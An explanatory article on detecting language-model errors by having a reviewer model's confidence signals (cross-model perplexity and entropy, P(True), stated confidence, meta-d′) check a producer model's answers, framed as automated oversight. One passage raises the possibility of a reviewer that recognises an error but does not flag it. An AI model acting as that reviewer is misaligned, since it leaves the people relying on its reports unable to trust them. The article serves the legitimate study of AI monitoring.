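# Using one AI model's confidence to check another model's output

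## What it means for one model to catch another's errors

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People use such models to answer questions, write software and draft reports, and some of the output is fluent but wrong. One way to find the errors is to have a model review the output. The *producer* is the model that wrote the output, and the *reviewer* is the model that checks it. They can be the same model, related models from one developer, or unrelated models. A *flag* is the reviewer's signal that an output may be wrong and that nobody should accept it as it stands.

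*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of this kind, built from medical exam questions. The producer, an early-2024 version of GPT-4, answered 319 multiple-choice questions and generally commented on each of the five options. The researchers had picked questions it tended to fail, so 255 answers were wrong and 64 right by the official key. Two clinicians then checked the answer to each question, with internet access. They reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question, and none of the clinicians agreed with the official key more than 59% of the time. The researchers set aside 97 questions on which neither clinician had arrived at the official answer. They gave the rest to five other models, the reviewers, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each reviewer judged whether GPT-4's written answer was correct or flawed, and a verdict of "flawed" is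 the flag.

A reviewer can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, objecting to a correct sentence and missing the real mistake. Recchia and colleagues therefore also tested whether the models could identify the specific error. The definitions below count any flag on a wrong output as a catch, whatever the reason, because the flag stops the output either way.

### Reading a model's confidence

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so anyone with access to these probabilities can see how likely the model found a given wording. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) give the example of a question about the year the United States entered the Second World War. The producer, a small open model called Llama-3-8B, answered "1942",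 but the right year is 1941. The reviewer, Qwen2.5-7B, processed the question and answer without generating any text, and assigned a low probability to "1942". That low probability can be used to flag the answer as a possible error.

The alternative is to prompt the model for an answer together with the probability, from 0 to 1, that the answer is correct, as in the experiments that Kim and Kang (2026) report in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. This is often the only option because most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities, as Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. The two methods can also be combined. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the prompt asks the model whether a proposed answer is correct, and the score is the probability the model gives to "True" as opposed to "False", regardless of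 which word it would have written.

All of these yield a number, so someone has to choose the cut-off at which an output is flagged. A stricter cut-off catches more errors but also flags more good work. *Finding GPT-4's Mistakes with GPT-4* (2024) describes a similar trade-off in CriticGPT, OpenAI's model for finding mistakes in ChatGPT's code. A search setting controlled how aggressively CriticGPT looked for problems, and with a more aggressive search it found more real problems but also invented more.

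### Three rates

The *catch rate* is the share of the producer's wrong outputs that the reviewer flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of the producer's correct outputs that the reviewer flags. *Residual error* is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is what matters to whoever uses the output. These labels vary between papers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses "false positive" for a wrong answer that the reviewer accepts, so a high false-positive rate in that paper means a low catch rate.

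If the producer is wrong in a share e of cases, and the reviewer has catch rate c and false-alarm rate f, then

residual error = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

The formula divides the number of wrong outputs the reviewer accepts by the total number it accepts. If the reviewer flags at random, c equals f and the formula reduces to e, so the accepted outputs are no more reliable than before, no matter how many it flags. Residual error falls only when the reviewer flags wrong outputs at a higher rate than correct ones.

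Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which errors the reviewer missed, so most of the evidence comes from questions with an answer key or work with planted errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used 30 pieces of software, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors, and gave credit only when a reviewer's complaint matched a planted error by location and wording. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%, but Song's design does not show whether the gain came from using a different model or a more capable one.

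OpenAI runs an automatic reviewer on every code change its engineers propose. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that the reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by the company's coding agent, and that authors alter their code in response to 46% of those comments. These figures don't show what share of bugs the reviewer catches. In ordinary use nobody has planted the errors, so there is no count of the bugs that neither the reviewer nor anyone else noticed.

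### Where the missed errors come from

Some wrong outputs are much harder for a given reviewer than others. If the reviewer, answering alone, would have got the item right, it has something to set against the producer's mistake. If it would have got the item wrong too, the item is a *shared error*, and the reviewer may find the wrong answer perfectly plausible. Let s be the share of the producer's errors that are shared errors. Let k be the rate at which the reviewer flags errors on items it would have got right, and u the rate at which it flags shared errors. Then

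catch rate = (1 − s)k + su.

This weighted average of two flag rates is arithmetic rather than an empirical result, so it holds for any producer and any reviewer. It does not determine the values of s, k and u.

There is good reason to expect u to be lower than k. Gorbett and Jana measured how improbable the reviewer found the producer's answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and grouped the questions by which of the two models was right. When only the producer was wrong, the measure averaged about nine times its mean in the other cases, which included those where both models were wrong. The producer's own uncertainty hardly differed between the groups. Kim and Kang gave models their own wrong answers to rate and found that the models' stated confidence was biased towards those answers. A reviewer with that bias will accept the mistakes it would have made itself.

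Still, u can be above zero. Two models can fail the same item with different answers, and the mismatch may be enough to raise doubt. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one. Trębacz and colleagues observe that writing a correct code change often takes a broad search, while refuting an incorrect one usually takes a few targeted checks. Similarly, k can be below 1, since a reviewer that would have answered correctly on its own may accept a well-argued wrong answer after seeing it.

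Suppose a producer writes 1,000 outputs and 200 of them are wrong. Let s = 0.6, k = 0.9 and u = 0.3, and let the false-alarm rate be 10%. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Producer's output | Number | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, reviewer alone would be right | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Wrong, shared error | 120 | 36 | 84 |
| Correct | 800 | 80 | 720 |
| All | 1,000 | 188 | 812 |

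The reviewer catches 108 errors and misses 92, a catch rate of 54%. Of the 812 outputs it accepts, 92 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% without review to about 11.3% among accepted outputs. But the reviewer also holds up 80 correct outputs.

Of the 92 errors that slip through, 84 are shared errors that the reviewer doesn't flag, or *shared blind spots*. If the reviewer were flawless on the items it understands (k = 1), the other 8 would be caught, but residual error would fall only to about 10.4%. Either halving s to 0.3 or doubling u to 0.6 would instead lower it to 7.2%. With these numbers, residual error falls much more when the reviewer knows more of what the producer gets wrong, or flags more of what it doesn't know itself, than when it becomes more reliable on items it already understands. The value of s has to be measured for each pair of models, because the same reviewer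 can share most of one producer's errors and few of another's.

### Three meanings of "sufficient"

The claim that a reviewer's confidence is "enough" to catch errors has three versions of differing strength, and people often treat evidence for a weak version as evidence for a strong one.

The weakest claim is that the reviewer adds information to the producer's own confidence, and it has decent support. Gorbett and Jana report their results as AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On MMLU, the reviewer's surprise at the answer averaged 0.73, against 0.59 for the producer's own uncertainty. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) found that even in the 5% of cases where the producer's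 own uncertainty was lowest, disagreement with other models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. But the extra information is not guaranteed. When Gorbett and Jana used Mistral-7B as producer and Qwen2.5-7B as reviewer on a set of trivia questions, the reviewer signal scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while the producer's own uncertainty scored 0.85. They attribute this to the two models failing in the same way. Their models also had at most 8 billion parameters, well short of the strongest systems in use.

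A stronger claim is that review brings residual error under a stated limit. A reviewer can add information without achieving this. In the worked example, 11.3% of the outputs the reviewer accepts are wrong, which would satisfy a user who tolerates 12% but not one who tolerates 10%. Lu and colleagues use a similar measure, *verifier gain*, which is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the producer's accuracy before any review. In the example, the gain is 88.7% minus 80%, or 8.7 percentage points. The gain alone cannot show that a limit has been met, because the residual error also depends on the producer's initial accuracy. The acceptable limit depends on the use and on the consequences of false alarms.

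The strongest claim, and the one examined here, is that the reviewer's confidence alone keeps residual error under the limit. Nobody runs the program, looks up the source or reads the accepted output before it takes effect. Flagged cases may still go to a stronger model, a tool or a person, which is called *escalation*, but the 812 accepted outputs in the example would be checked only by the reviewer's confidence.

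Success in a working system is weaker evidence for that claim than it looks. OpenAI's code reviewer can access the whole repository and run code, and Trębacz and colleagues found that giving a model these abilities made it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. So some of the reviewer's performance comes from test runs and extra context rather than from the model's sense of what it knows. OpenAI also uses the reviewer alongside several other safeguards, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

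### Why supervisors want such a reviewer

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) traces two versions of the problem. A 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others concerned training AI well with limited human supervision, and a 2022 paper by Samuel Bowman and others concerned systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

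The pressing problem is already a shortage of human attention. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues, who argue that the volume threatens to overwhelm human review long before the output becomes too hard for experts to follow. They quote an OpenAI researcher, posting as roon, who wrote that staff had no real choice but to have another instance of the Astra model read what the first had written. In a talk on the same code reviewer, Trębacz said that people's ability to verify code has to increase as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

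If people could rely on a reviewer model's confidence without other checks, they would have to look at 188 outputs instead of 1,000 in the worked example. In the medical case, each output they could skip would save a clinician half an hour. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using the formal protocols from the scalable oversight literature in production. OpenAI does use its reviewer in production, but as one layer among several, and engineers decide what to do about its comments.

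All of this assumes that the reviewer reports its doubts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies a core research gap in that no one has verified the alignment of the overseeing AIs, meaning whether their aims match those of the people relying on them. In the split above, a reviewer that recognised an error but didn't flag it would have a low k on items it understood, and teaching it more would not raise the catch rate.

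## Four signals a reviewer can give

A reviewer's confidence can be about any of four things: its own answer to the question, the producer's words, the claim that the producer's answer is correct, or the reviewer's verdict. Researchers use "confidence" for all four, and a finding about one often doesn't hold for another. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly notes that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is poorly calibrated, or vice versa.

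### One wrong answer, four readings

In the earlier example, the producer is asked what year the United States entered the Second World War. It answers "1942" with high confidence, so its uncertainty can't be used to detect the error. The reviewer would correctly answer "1941". The numbers below are illustrative, and each year counts as one token.

One signal is the reviewer's *doubt about its own answer*. The reviewer answers the question without seeing the producer's output, and its doubt can be measured from its token probabilities, a confidence score it states, or how often its repeated attempts disagree. Here it gives "1941" a probability of 0.90, so it has little doubt.

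*Surprise* is how improbable the reviewer finds the producer's words. This one gives "1942" a probability of 0.02.

*P(True)*, introduced by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, is the probability the reviewer assigns to "True" when prompted to judge whether the producer's answer is correct. A reviewer that can give the right year itself should assign a low probability, but models can answer a question correctly and still do badly on this test. Suppose this reviewer assigns 0.55.

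The reviewer reports its *confidence in the verdict* after reaching one. For example, it might write out its reasoning, conclude that the answer is flawed, and give its confidence in that conclusion as 0.95.

| Signal | Reading | What a simple rule would do |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about its own answer | Low (0.90 on "1941") | Accept |
| Surprise at the producer's words | High (0.02 on "1942") | Flag |
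| P(True) | 0.55 | Accept, with a cut-off of 0.5 |
| Confidence in the verdict "flawed" | 0.95 | Flag, if the rule takes the verdict into account |

The reviewer's doubt about its own answer fails here because it doesn't depend on the output under review. It would be the same if the producer had written "1941". It measures how hard the question is for the reviewer, which may or may not predict where the producer goes wrong. To use what the reviewer knows, a system also has to compare its answer with the producer's.

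Confidence in the verdict can be interpreted only alongside the verdict itself. A score of 0.95 is a reason to reject the answer if the verdict is "flawed" and a reason to accept it if the verdict is "correct", so a rule that flagged only low confidence would miss this error. If both scores come from the same True-or-False token, they hold the same information, because confidence in the verdict is then the larger of P(True) and 1 − P(True). They can hold different information, as in the table, when the reviewer reasons before deciding or states its confidence as a number.

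### Perplexity and entropy

Gorbett and Jana turn surprise into a number with *cross-model perplexity*:

CMP = exp[ −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ].

Here x is the question, yₜ is the t-th token of the producer's answer, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p is the probability the reviewer assigns. The formula averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities and then takes the exponential of that average. For a one-token answer, the perplexity is 1 divided by the token's probability, so a probability of 0.02 gives a perplexity of 50 and a probability of 0.9 gives about 1.1.

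The same pass through the reviewer also yields *cross-model entropy*:

CME = −(1/T) Σₜ Σ_w p(w | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log p(w | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where w runs over every token in the vocabulary. Entropy is high when the reviewer spreads its probability over many possible tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. Suppose that on a four-option question the reviewer gives B 0.90, A and D 0.04 each, and C 0.02. The entropy is about 0.43, where an even spread over the four options would give 1.39. If the producer chose C, the perplexity is 50. If it chose B, the perplexity is 1.1. The entropy is 0.43 in both cases.

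This follows from the formula, because a one-token answer has no earlier answer tokens to condition on. Cross-model entropy then doesn't depend on what the producer wrote and measures only the reviewer's uncertainty about its own answer. In longer answers, the producer's earlier words do affect the entropy, because an odd beginning may make the reviewer more uncertain.

Both measures have known weaknesses. Perplexity can penalise a correct answer because the reviewer would have worded it differently, and Gorbett and Jana consider entropy more robust to this. Perplexity can also miss an error that sounds natural to a language model. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) measured how likely the wrong steps in mathematical solutions were according to an 8-billion-parameter model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.33 for language models' errors and 0.11 for students' errors. Two other models of similar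 size showed the same pattern. Perplexity is therefore less likely to flag an error when another language model made it than when a person did.

### How well surprise finds errors

Gorbett and Jana used seven open models from five families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, and paired them so that the reviewer was at least as accurate as the producer. They tested up to 2,000 questions from each benchmark: MMLU, TriviaQA (trivia questions, with and without a supporting passage) and GSM8K (multi-step arithmetic word problems). For comparison, they calculated the producer's own entropy on its answers. The table gives the mean AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

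| Benchmark | Producer's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| TriviaQA, with passage | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

On MMLU, cross-model perplexity beat the producer's entropy in 12 of 15 pairs. The producers answered these questions with a single token, so cross-model entropy's score of 0.63 reflects only the reviewer's doubt about its own answer. Taking the producer's choice into account raised the score by 0.10.

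On trivia, the producer's own signal was often as good as the reviewer's. Gorbett and Jana report both entropy and perplexity for each model. If we compare the better of the two measures from each model, the producer's was better in 6 of 14 pairs with a passage and in 6 of 15 without one. With a passage, cross-model perplexity alone beat the producer's entropy in only five pairs. In four of those, the producer was the smallest model, Gemma-270M, which got 22% of the questions right.

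The two cross-model signals can also disagree sharply. When Qwen2.5-7B reviewed OLMo-7B's answers to trivia questions that came with a passage, perplexity scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, while entropy scored 0.84. Sensitivity to wording may explain the difference, since trivia answers can be several tokens long and the same fact can be worded in several ways. A user without an answer key couldn't tell which signal to trust.

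The gains on GSM8K are small. One reason may be that perplexity averages over the whole answer, and a worked solution can contain a single wrong number among many routine words. If the reviewer assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of 99 tokens and 0.02 to one wrong token, the perplexity is 1.15, compared with 1.11 if all 100 tokens get 0.9. But averaging can't be the whole explanation, because when Gorbett and Jana calculated perplexity on the final answer alone for eight pairs, the mean AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62. The reviewer scores the final answer after processing the steps before it, so a wrong answer that follows from a wrong step may still get a high probability.

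Having the reviewer solve the problem itself takes more compute but did far better. The system flagged the producer's answer if it differed from the reviewer's. On GSM8K this scored 0.90, averaged over the pairs in which the reviewer was more than five percentage points more accurate. Much of this depends on the reviewer's accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B solves 90% of the problems, so its answers are close to an answer key, and using it as the reviewer scored at least 0.92 for every producer. With Llama-3-8B, which solves 61%, the scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. On MMLU, over the same kind of pairs, comparing answers scored 0.76 and perplexity scored 0.75, so having the reviewer write its own answer adds little when the answer is a single letter.

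### Does a different family matter more than ability?

Gorbett and Jana conclude that on questions like those in MMLU, a difference in architecture, rather than a gap in ability, drives error detection. They use "architecture" to mean model family, and models from different families also differ in training data and developer. Their main evidence is that the AUROC of cross-model perplexity barely correlated with the accuracy gap between reviewer and producer (0.12). The best AUROC, 0.90, came from two models of about the same size, with OLMo-7B as producer and Qwen2.5-7B as reviewer.

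Their own pair-by-pair results make this hard to accept. On MMLU, the two pairs from the same family averaged 0.83, and the 13 pairs from different families averaged 0.71. That comparison favours the same-family pairs, because both of them had a large model as reviewer. A fairer test keeps the producer the same and compares two large reviewers. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the larger model from its family scored 0.84 and Llama-3-8B scored 0.75. For Llama-1B, the larger model from its family scored 0.82 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.79, even though Qwen2.5-7B is more accurate on MMLU. Seven such comparisons are possible across all the benchmarks, and the same-family reviewer scored higher in each, although by 0.02 or less on GSM8K.

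The reviewer's ability also matters when the producer stays the same. With Gemma-270M as the producer on MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.83 as reviewer, Llama-3-8B scored 0.71, and the two smallest reviewers scored about 0.56 and 0.57. These scores follow the order of the reviewers' own accuracy, which was 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, 62% for Llama-3-8B and a little over 40% for the two smallest. Across all 15 pairs, the average score was 0.78 when Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3-8B was the reviewer and 0.57 otherwise.

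The accuracy gap hides this effect because a wide gap can mean either a strong reviewer or a very weak producer. Gemma-270M got 24% of the MMLU questions right, about the same as guessing among four options. A reviewer with 42% accuracy was therefore 18 points ahead but still too inaccurate to be of much use.

On trivia questions that came with a passage, Gorbett and Jana did find that a wider ability gap between reviewer and producer went with better detection (a correlation of 0.63), and they accept that a stronger reviewer helps there. Their results still support the narrower claim that a model of similar size from another family can be a useful reviewer. Showing that family matters more than ability would require pairs of equally able models from the same family, and the experiment had none. It also had no reviewer weaker than its producer.

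### Asking whether the answer is correct

Researchers usually calculate P(True) at the first token of the reviewer's response, from the probabilities of the two words alone:

P(True) = p("True") / [p("True") + p("False")].

Aditya Phalod's *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* first adds up the probabilities of several spellings of each word, such as versions in capitals. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) uses the same ratio with "YES" and "NO".

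Gorbett and Jana tried this method with their reviewers, using the probability of "Yes" as the score. The mean AUROC was 0.52 on MMLU and 0.51 and 0.53 on the two versions of TriviaQA, hardly better than guessing. Comparing the same reviewers' own answers with the producers' answers had given an AUROC of 0.76 on MMLU. The reviewers' own answers contained enough information to catch many of the errors, but their responses to the direct question did not reflect it.

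The result for GSM8K is less clear. P(True) averaged 0.60 in the main comparison and 0.46 in a separate test on eight pairs. For Llama-1B reviewed by Llama-3-8B, the two figures were 0.69 and 0.42. A score that changes this much between two runs on the same benchmark probably depends on details of the set-up.

Phalod studied the special case in which the producer and reviewer are the same model. Five open models of up to 8 billion parameters chose answers to multiple-choice questions and then judged their own choices. Phalod took the option with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice, rather than having the model write an answer. Phalod then tested whether P(True) improved on the baseline, which was the probability of that choice.

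On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult reasoning and knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC rose from 0.555 with the baseline to 0.886 with P(True). On TruthfulQA it rose only from 0.593 to 0.667. For some models, P(True) had a lower AUROC than the baseline. TinyLlama-1.1B's fell from 0.562 to 0.363 on TruthfulQA, which means it usually gave its wrong answers a higher P(True) than its right ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is about the same size as Qwen2.5-7B, but its AUROC fell from 0.614 to 0.494 on TruthfulQA and also fell on ARC-Challenge.

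For someone who can tolerate a residual error of 10%, the difference between the two tests is larger than it appears from the AUROC figures. On ARC-Challenge, they could keep 46% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers using P(True) and 1% using the baseline. On TruthfulQA, they could keep only 0.3% using P(True), so almost every answer would have needed another check.

Part of the improvement on ARC-Challenge may come from a weak baseline. Averaging log-probability per token can favour an option that the model would never have written, and a model may easily recognise such an option as wrong. Phalod also tried each option's total log-probability, which requires no second prompt. This scored 0.753 on ARC-Challenge and 0.742 on TruthfulQA, where it beat P(True). However, the totals sometimes pick different answers from the averages, so the two methods were not ranking exactly the same errors.

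Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B, with very different results. It scored between 0.51 and 0.57 when judging other models' answers on MMLU, and 0.886 when judging its own answers on ARC-Challenge. The studies also extracted the probability in different ways, so they can't show whether the benchmark, the source of the answers or the extraction method made the difference.

P(True) also leaves some of the model's information unused. Gulati and Wunder trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations just before it gave its verdict. They tested this on three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and two sets of mathematics problems. Reviewing the 5% of answers that the classifier ranked as most doubtful caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than reviewing the 5% that the YES-or-NO score ranked as most doubtful. But the classifier needs labelled examples of right and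 wrong answers, and it became less accurate when they moved it to a different dataset and set-up.

### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular false beliefs, on subjects such as health, law, finance and politics. These errors are hard for a model to catch by checking its own answers. A model may catch a calculation error on a second look because it has learned information that contradicts its answer. But a misconception can survive the check because the false claim occurs often in the model's training text, so the model rates it as likely when answering and still rates it as plausible when checking.

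The same can happen with a separate reviewer that learned from similar text. When it shares the producer's error, it may show low uncertainty about its own answer, low surprise at the producer's answer and a high P(True), so all three signals would support accepting the error.

Phalod warns that the two benchmarks differ in several ways, so the weak results on TruthfulQA can't be attributed to misconceptions alone. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) calculated P(True) for models judging their own answers. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 on TruthfulQA and 0.62 on MMLU, so it was better at spotting its own errors on the questions about misconceptions. The much smaller Ministral-3B did worse on TruthfulQA (0.57) than on MMLU (0.67).

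### When the reviewer reasons first

Many automated reviewers write an analysis before they give a verdict. This may improve the verdict, but it makes the probability of the verdict token harder to use. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) explains that the model has already committed to a decision in its reasoning by the time it reaches the verdict, so the token only copies that decision. A probability close to 1 then shows that the verdict matches the reasoning, even if the reasoning is poor.

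*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) measured this effect with GPT-4.1-mini as reviewer. In more than 99% of cases on three public benchmarks, the model gave its verdict a probability above 0.999. The AUROC for separating the reviewer's right verdicts from its wrong ones by this score was 0.37 on a test of whether summaries agreed with their sources, and 0.52 and 0.51 on two fact-checking tests. These figures are not comparable with Gorbett and Jana's, which measure how well a score separates the producer's right answers from its wrong ones.

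The score was useful for some checks. On internal checks at Indeed, the jobs site where Qi and colleagues work, its performance ranged from 0.60 on a check for overpromising to 0.995 on a grammar check. Their alternative looks for signs of problems in the written analysis, such as intermediate conclusions that contradict the verdict. It scored between 0.72 and 0.91 on the public benchmarks, using weights they fitted on examples with known answers.

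P(True) has a related problem with reasoning models, whose responses don't begin with "True" or "False". *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) instead searches backwards from the end of the response for the last occurrence of either word and takes the probabilities there. The model has finished reasoning by that point, so the score may show the same near-certainty that Qi and colleagues found.

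### Evidence from larger models

Both Phalod and Gorbett and Jana used small models. Newer work covers larger ones, but mostly when they assess their own answers.

In tests by Kapikiran and colleagues, P(True) did not reliably work better with a more capable model. GPT-4.1 was 1.6 to 2.1 times as accurate as Ministral-3B when each gave a single answer, but Ministral-3B had the higher AUROC on MMLU and on a set of medical entrance questions, where it scored 0.65 to GPT-4.1's 0.64. A larger model gets more questions right, but its remaining errors may be just as hard for it to recognise.

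Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, report much better results on trivia. In a second prompt, they asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash for the probability that their own answers were correct. The AUROC was 0.96 for Sonnet and 0.92 for DeepSeek. But the test had 99 questions, and Sonnet made only eight errors and DeepSeek nine, so each of Sonnet's errors accounts for an eighth of its score. Rewording the request without changing its meaning moved the stated probability across a cut-off of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers.

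Meyer and colleagues also measured uncertainty by having each model answer three more times. All three new answers repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. A model that has learned something false tends to repeat it, so agreement among its answers is weak evidence that they are right.

Other tests give conflicting results. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), P(True) scored between 0.51 and 0.61 for three models answering questions about tables. For Gemini it scored 0.51, while the confidence the model stated in words scored 0.81. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), by contrast, a score the model gave its own answer as part of its response performed close to chance, while the average probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.80. Since neither stated confidence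 nor token probability is better in general, a team would have to test both on its own task.

On research-level problems, a model's estimates of its own ability can be informative even when they are far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, then estimate its chance for each. It expected to settle 62% on average and settled 10%, but its estimates still ranked the problems with an AUROC of 0.71. Someone who took the estimates at face value would trust far too many of its proofs, though the ranking could help decide which to examine first.

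None of these studies measures how improbable another model's answer is according to a large model, the signal that did best in Gorbett and Jana's MMLU tests. Outsiders find this hard to measure when developers withhold token probabilities. According to Qi and colleagues, as of March 2026 Anthropic did not provide them for any version of Claude, and OpenAI did not provide them when its models used reasoning.

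## How well confidence separates right from wrong

ChatGPT's estimates of its chances on open geometry problems were far too high, but they still ranked the problems usefully. A reviewer can have good metacognitive sensitivity without good calibration, or the reverse. *Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well a model's confidence separates its correct judgements from its wrong ones, and AUROC is a common measure of it.

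### Two invented reviewers

Suppose two reviewers each give 1,000 verdicts, and each is right 800 times. Reviewer A assigns every verdict a confidence of 80%. Reviewer B assigns each verdict either 99% or 90%.

| Reviewer | Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| B | 99% | 700 | 665 | 95% |
| B | 90% | 300 | 135 | 45% |

Reviewer A is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its right and wrong verdicts all get the same score. Reviewer B is overconfident at both confidence levels but has an AUROC of 0.83. Someone who acts only on the verdicts B gives with 99% confidence will be wrong 5% of the time, while A's scores can't be used to pick out safer verdicts.

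A has a lower, and therefore better, expected calibration error than B (0 versus 0.16). This usual measure of calibration sorts confidence scores into bands and averages the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, giving more weight to bands with more scores. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses a similar pair of hypothetical models to argue that the measure gives the wrong model the better score.

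Anyone who has B's track record can repair its calibration by replacing 99% with 95% and 90% with 45%. The order of the verdicts stays the same, so the AUROC stays at 0.83. No replacement helps A, because all its verdicts have the same score and would get the same new one. Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method, fits a rising S-shaped curve to examples with known answers, so it also keeps the scores in the same order. A separate curve for each topic could reorder verdicts from different topics, but only because the topic adds information that the score didn't contain. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025), improving sensitivity typically means changing the model's architecture or training.

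Calibration is still useful for deciding which answers to trust. A person who will tolerate 5% errors has to know that the answers B scores at 99% are right 95% of the time, and learning this takes labelled examples from similar work. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a respondent gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. The scores separate right from wrong perfectly, but someone who took them at face value would trust every answer.

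### From d′ to metacognitive efficiency

AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but not how well it could have separated them given the information the model had. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, offers a way to compare the two.

A reviewer has to decide whether each output is flawed or correct. The theory treats everything the reviewer picks up about an output as a single number, the strength of the evidence that it is flawed. This number follows one normal distribution among correct outputs and another among flawed outputs, with the same spread but a higher average. The reviewer flags an output when the number exceeds a threshold, or *criterion*.

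The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is *d′* ("d-prime"). Nobody can observe the evidence directly, but two familiar rates are enough to calculate the distance:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal distribution, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The reviewer in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs had a catch rate of 54% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d′ of 0.10 − (−1.28), or 1.38. If it lowered its criterion until it flagged 20% of correct outputs, its catch rate would rise to about 71% at the same d′. Moving the criterion changes both rates but not d′, which measures how well the reviewer can tell flawed outputs from correct ones.

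Suppose the reviewer also rates its confidence in each verdict. An ideal observer would base the rating on the same evidence as the verdict, giving high confidence when the evidence was far from the criterion and low confidence when it was close. We can use this observer's d′ and criterion to calculate how often its right and wrong verdicts would receive each rating.

*Meta-d′* comes from running that calculation backwards. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the reviewer actually gave. Because meta-d′ and d′ are in the same units, dividing one by the other gives the *metacognitive efficiency*:

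metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ / d′.

A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4 has an efficiency of 0.7. Its confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones only as well as the confidence of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.4. An efficiency of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the information behind the verdict. Efficiency can exceed 1 if the reviewer gains information after the verdict, for instance by rechecking its work before giving the rating.

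### Why an accurate model can look self-aware

Even an ideal observer's confidence separates right from wrong better when the task is easier. The figures below follow from the theory for an observer that sees equal numbers of flawed and correct outputs and favours neither verdict.

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of confidence | Metacognitive efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 | 1 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 | 1 |

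Both observers make full use of their evidence. The second looks more self-aware because its evidence is stronger, so more of its right verdicts lie far from the criterion, while its errors tend to lie close to it. A model with a d′ of 2 and an efficiency of 0.7 would also have a higher AUROC than the first observer, even though it wastes part of its information.

Li and Steyvers compared 102 versions of open language models on CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test. The more accurate models also tended to have a higher AUROC for their confidence, with a correlation of 0.84 between the two measures. A few Llama versions were exceptions, with low accuracy but high AUROC.

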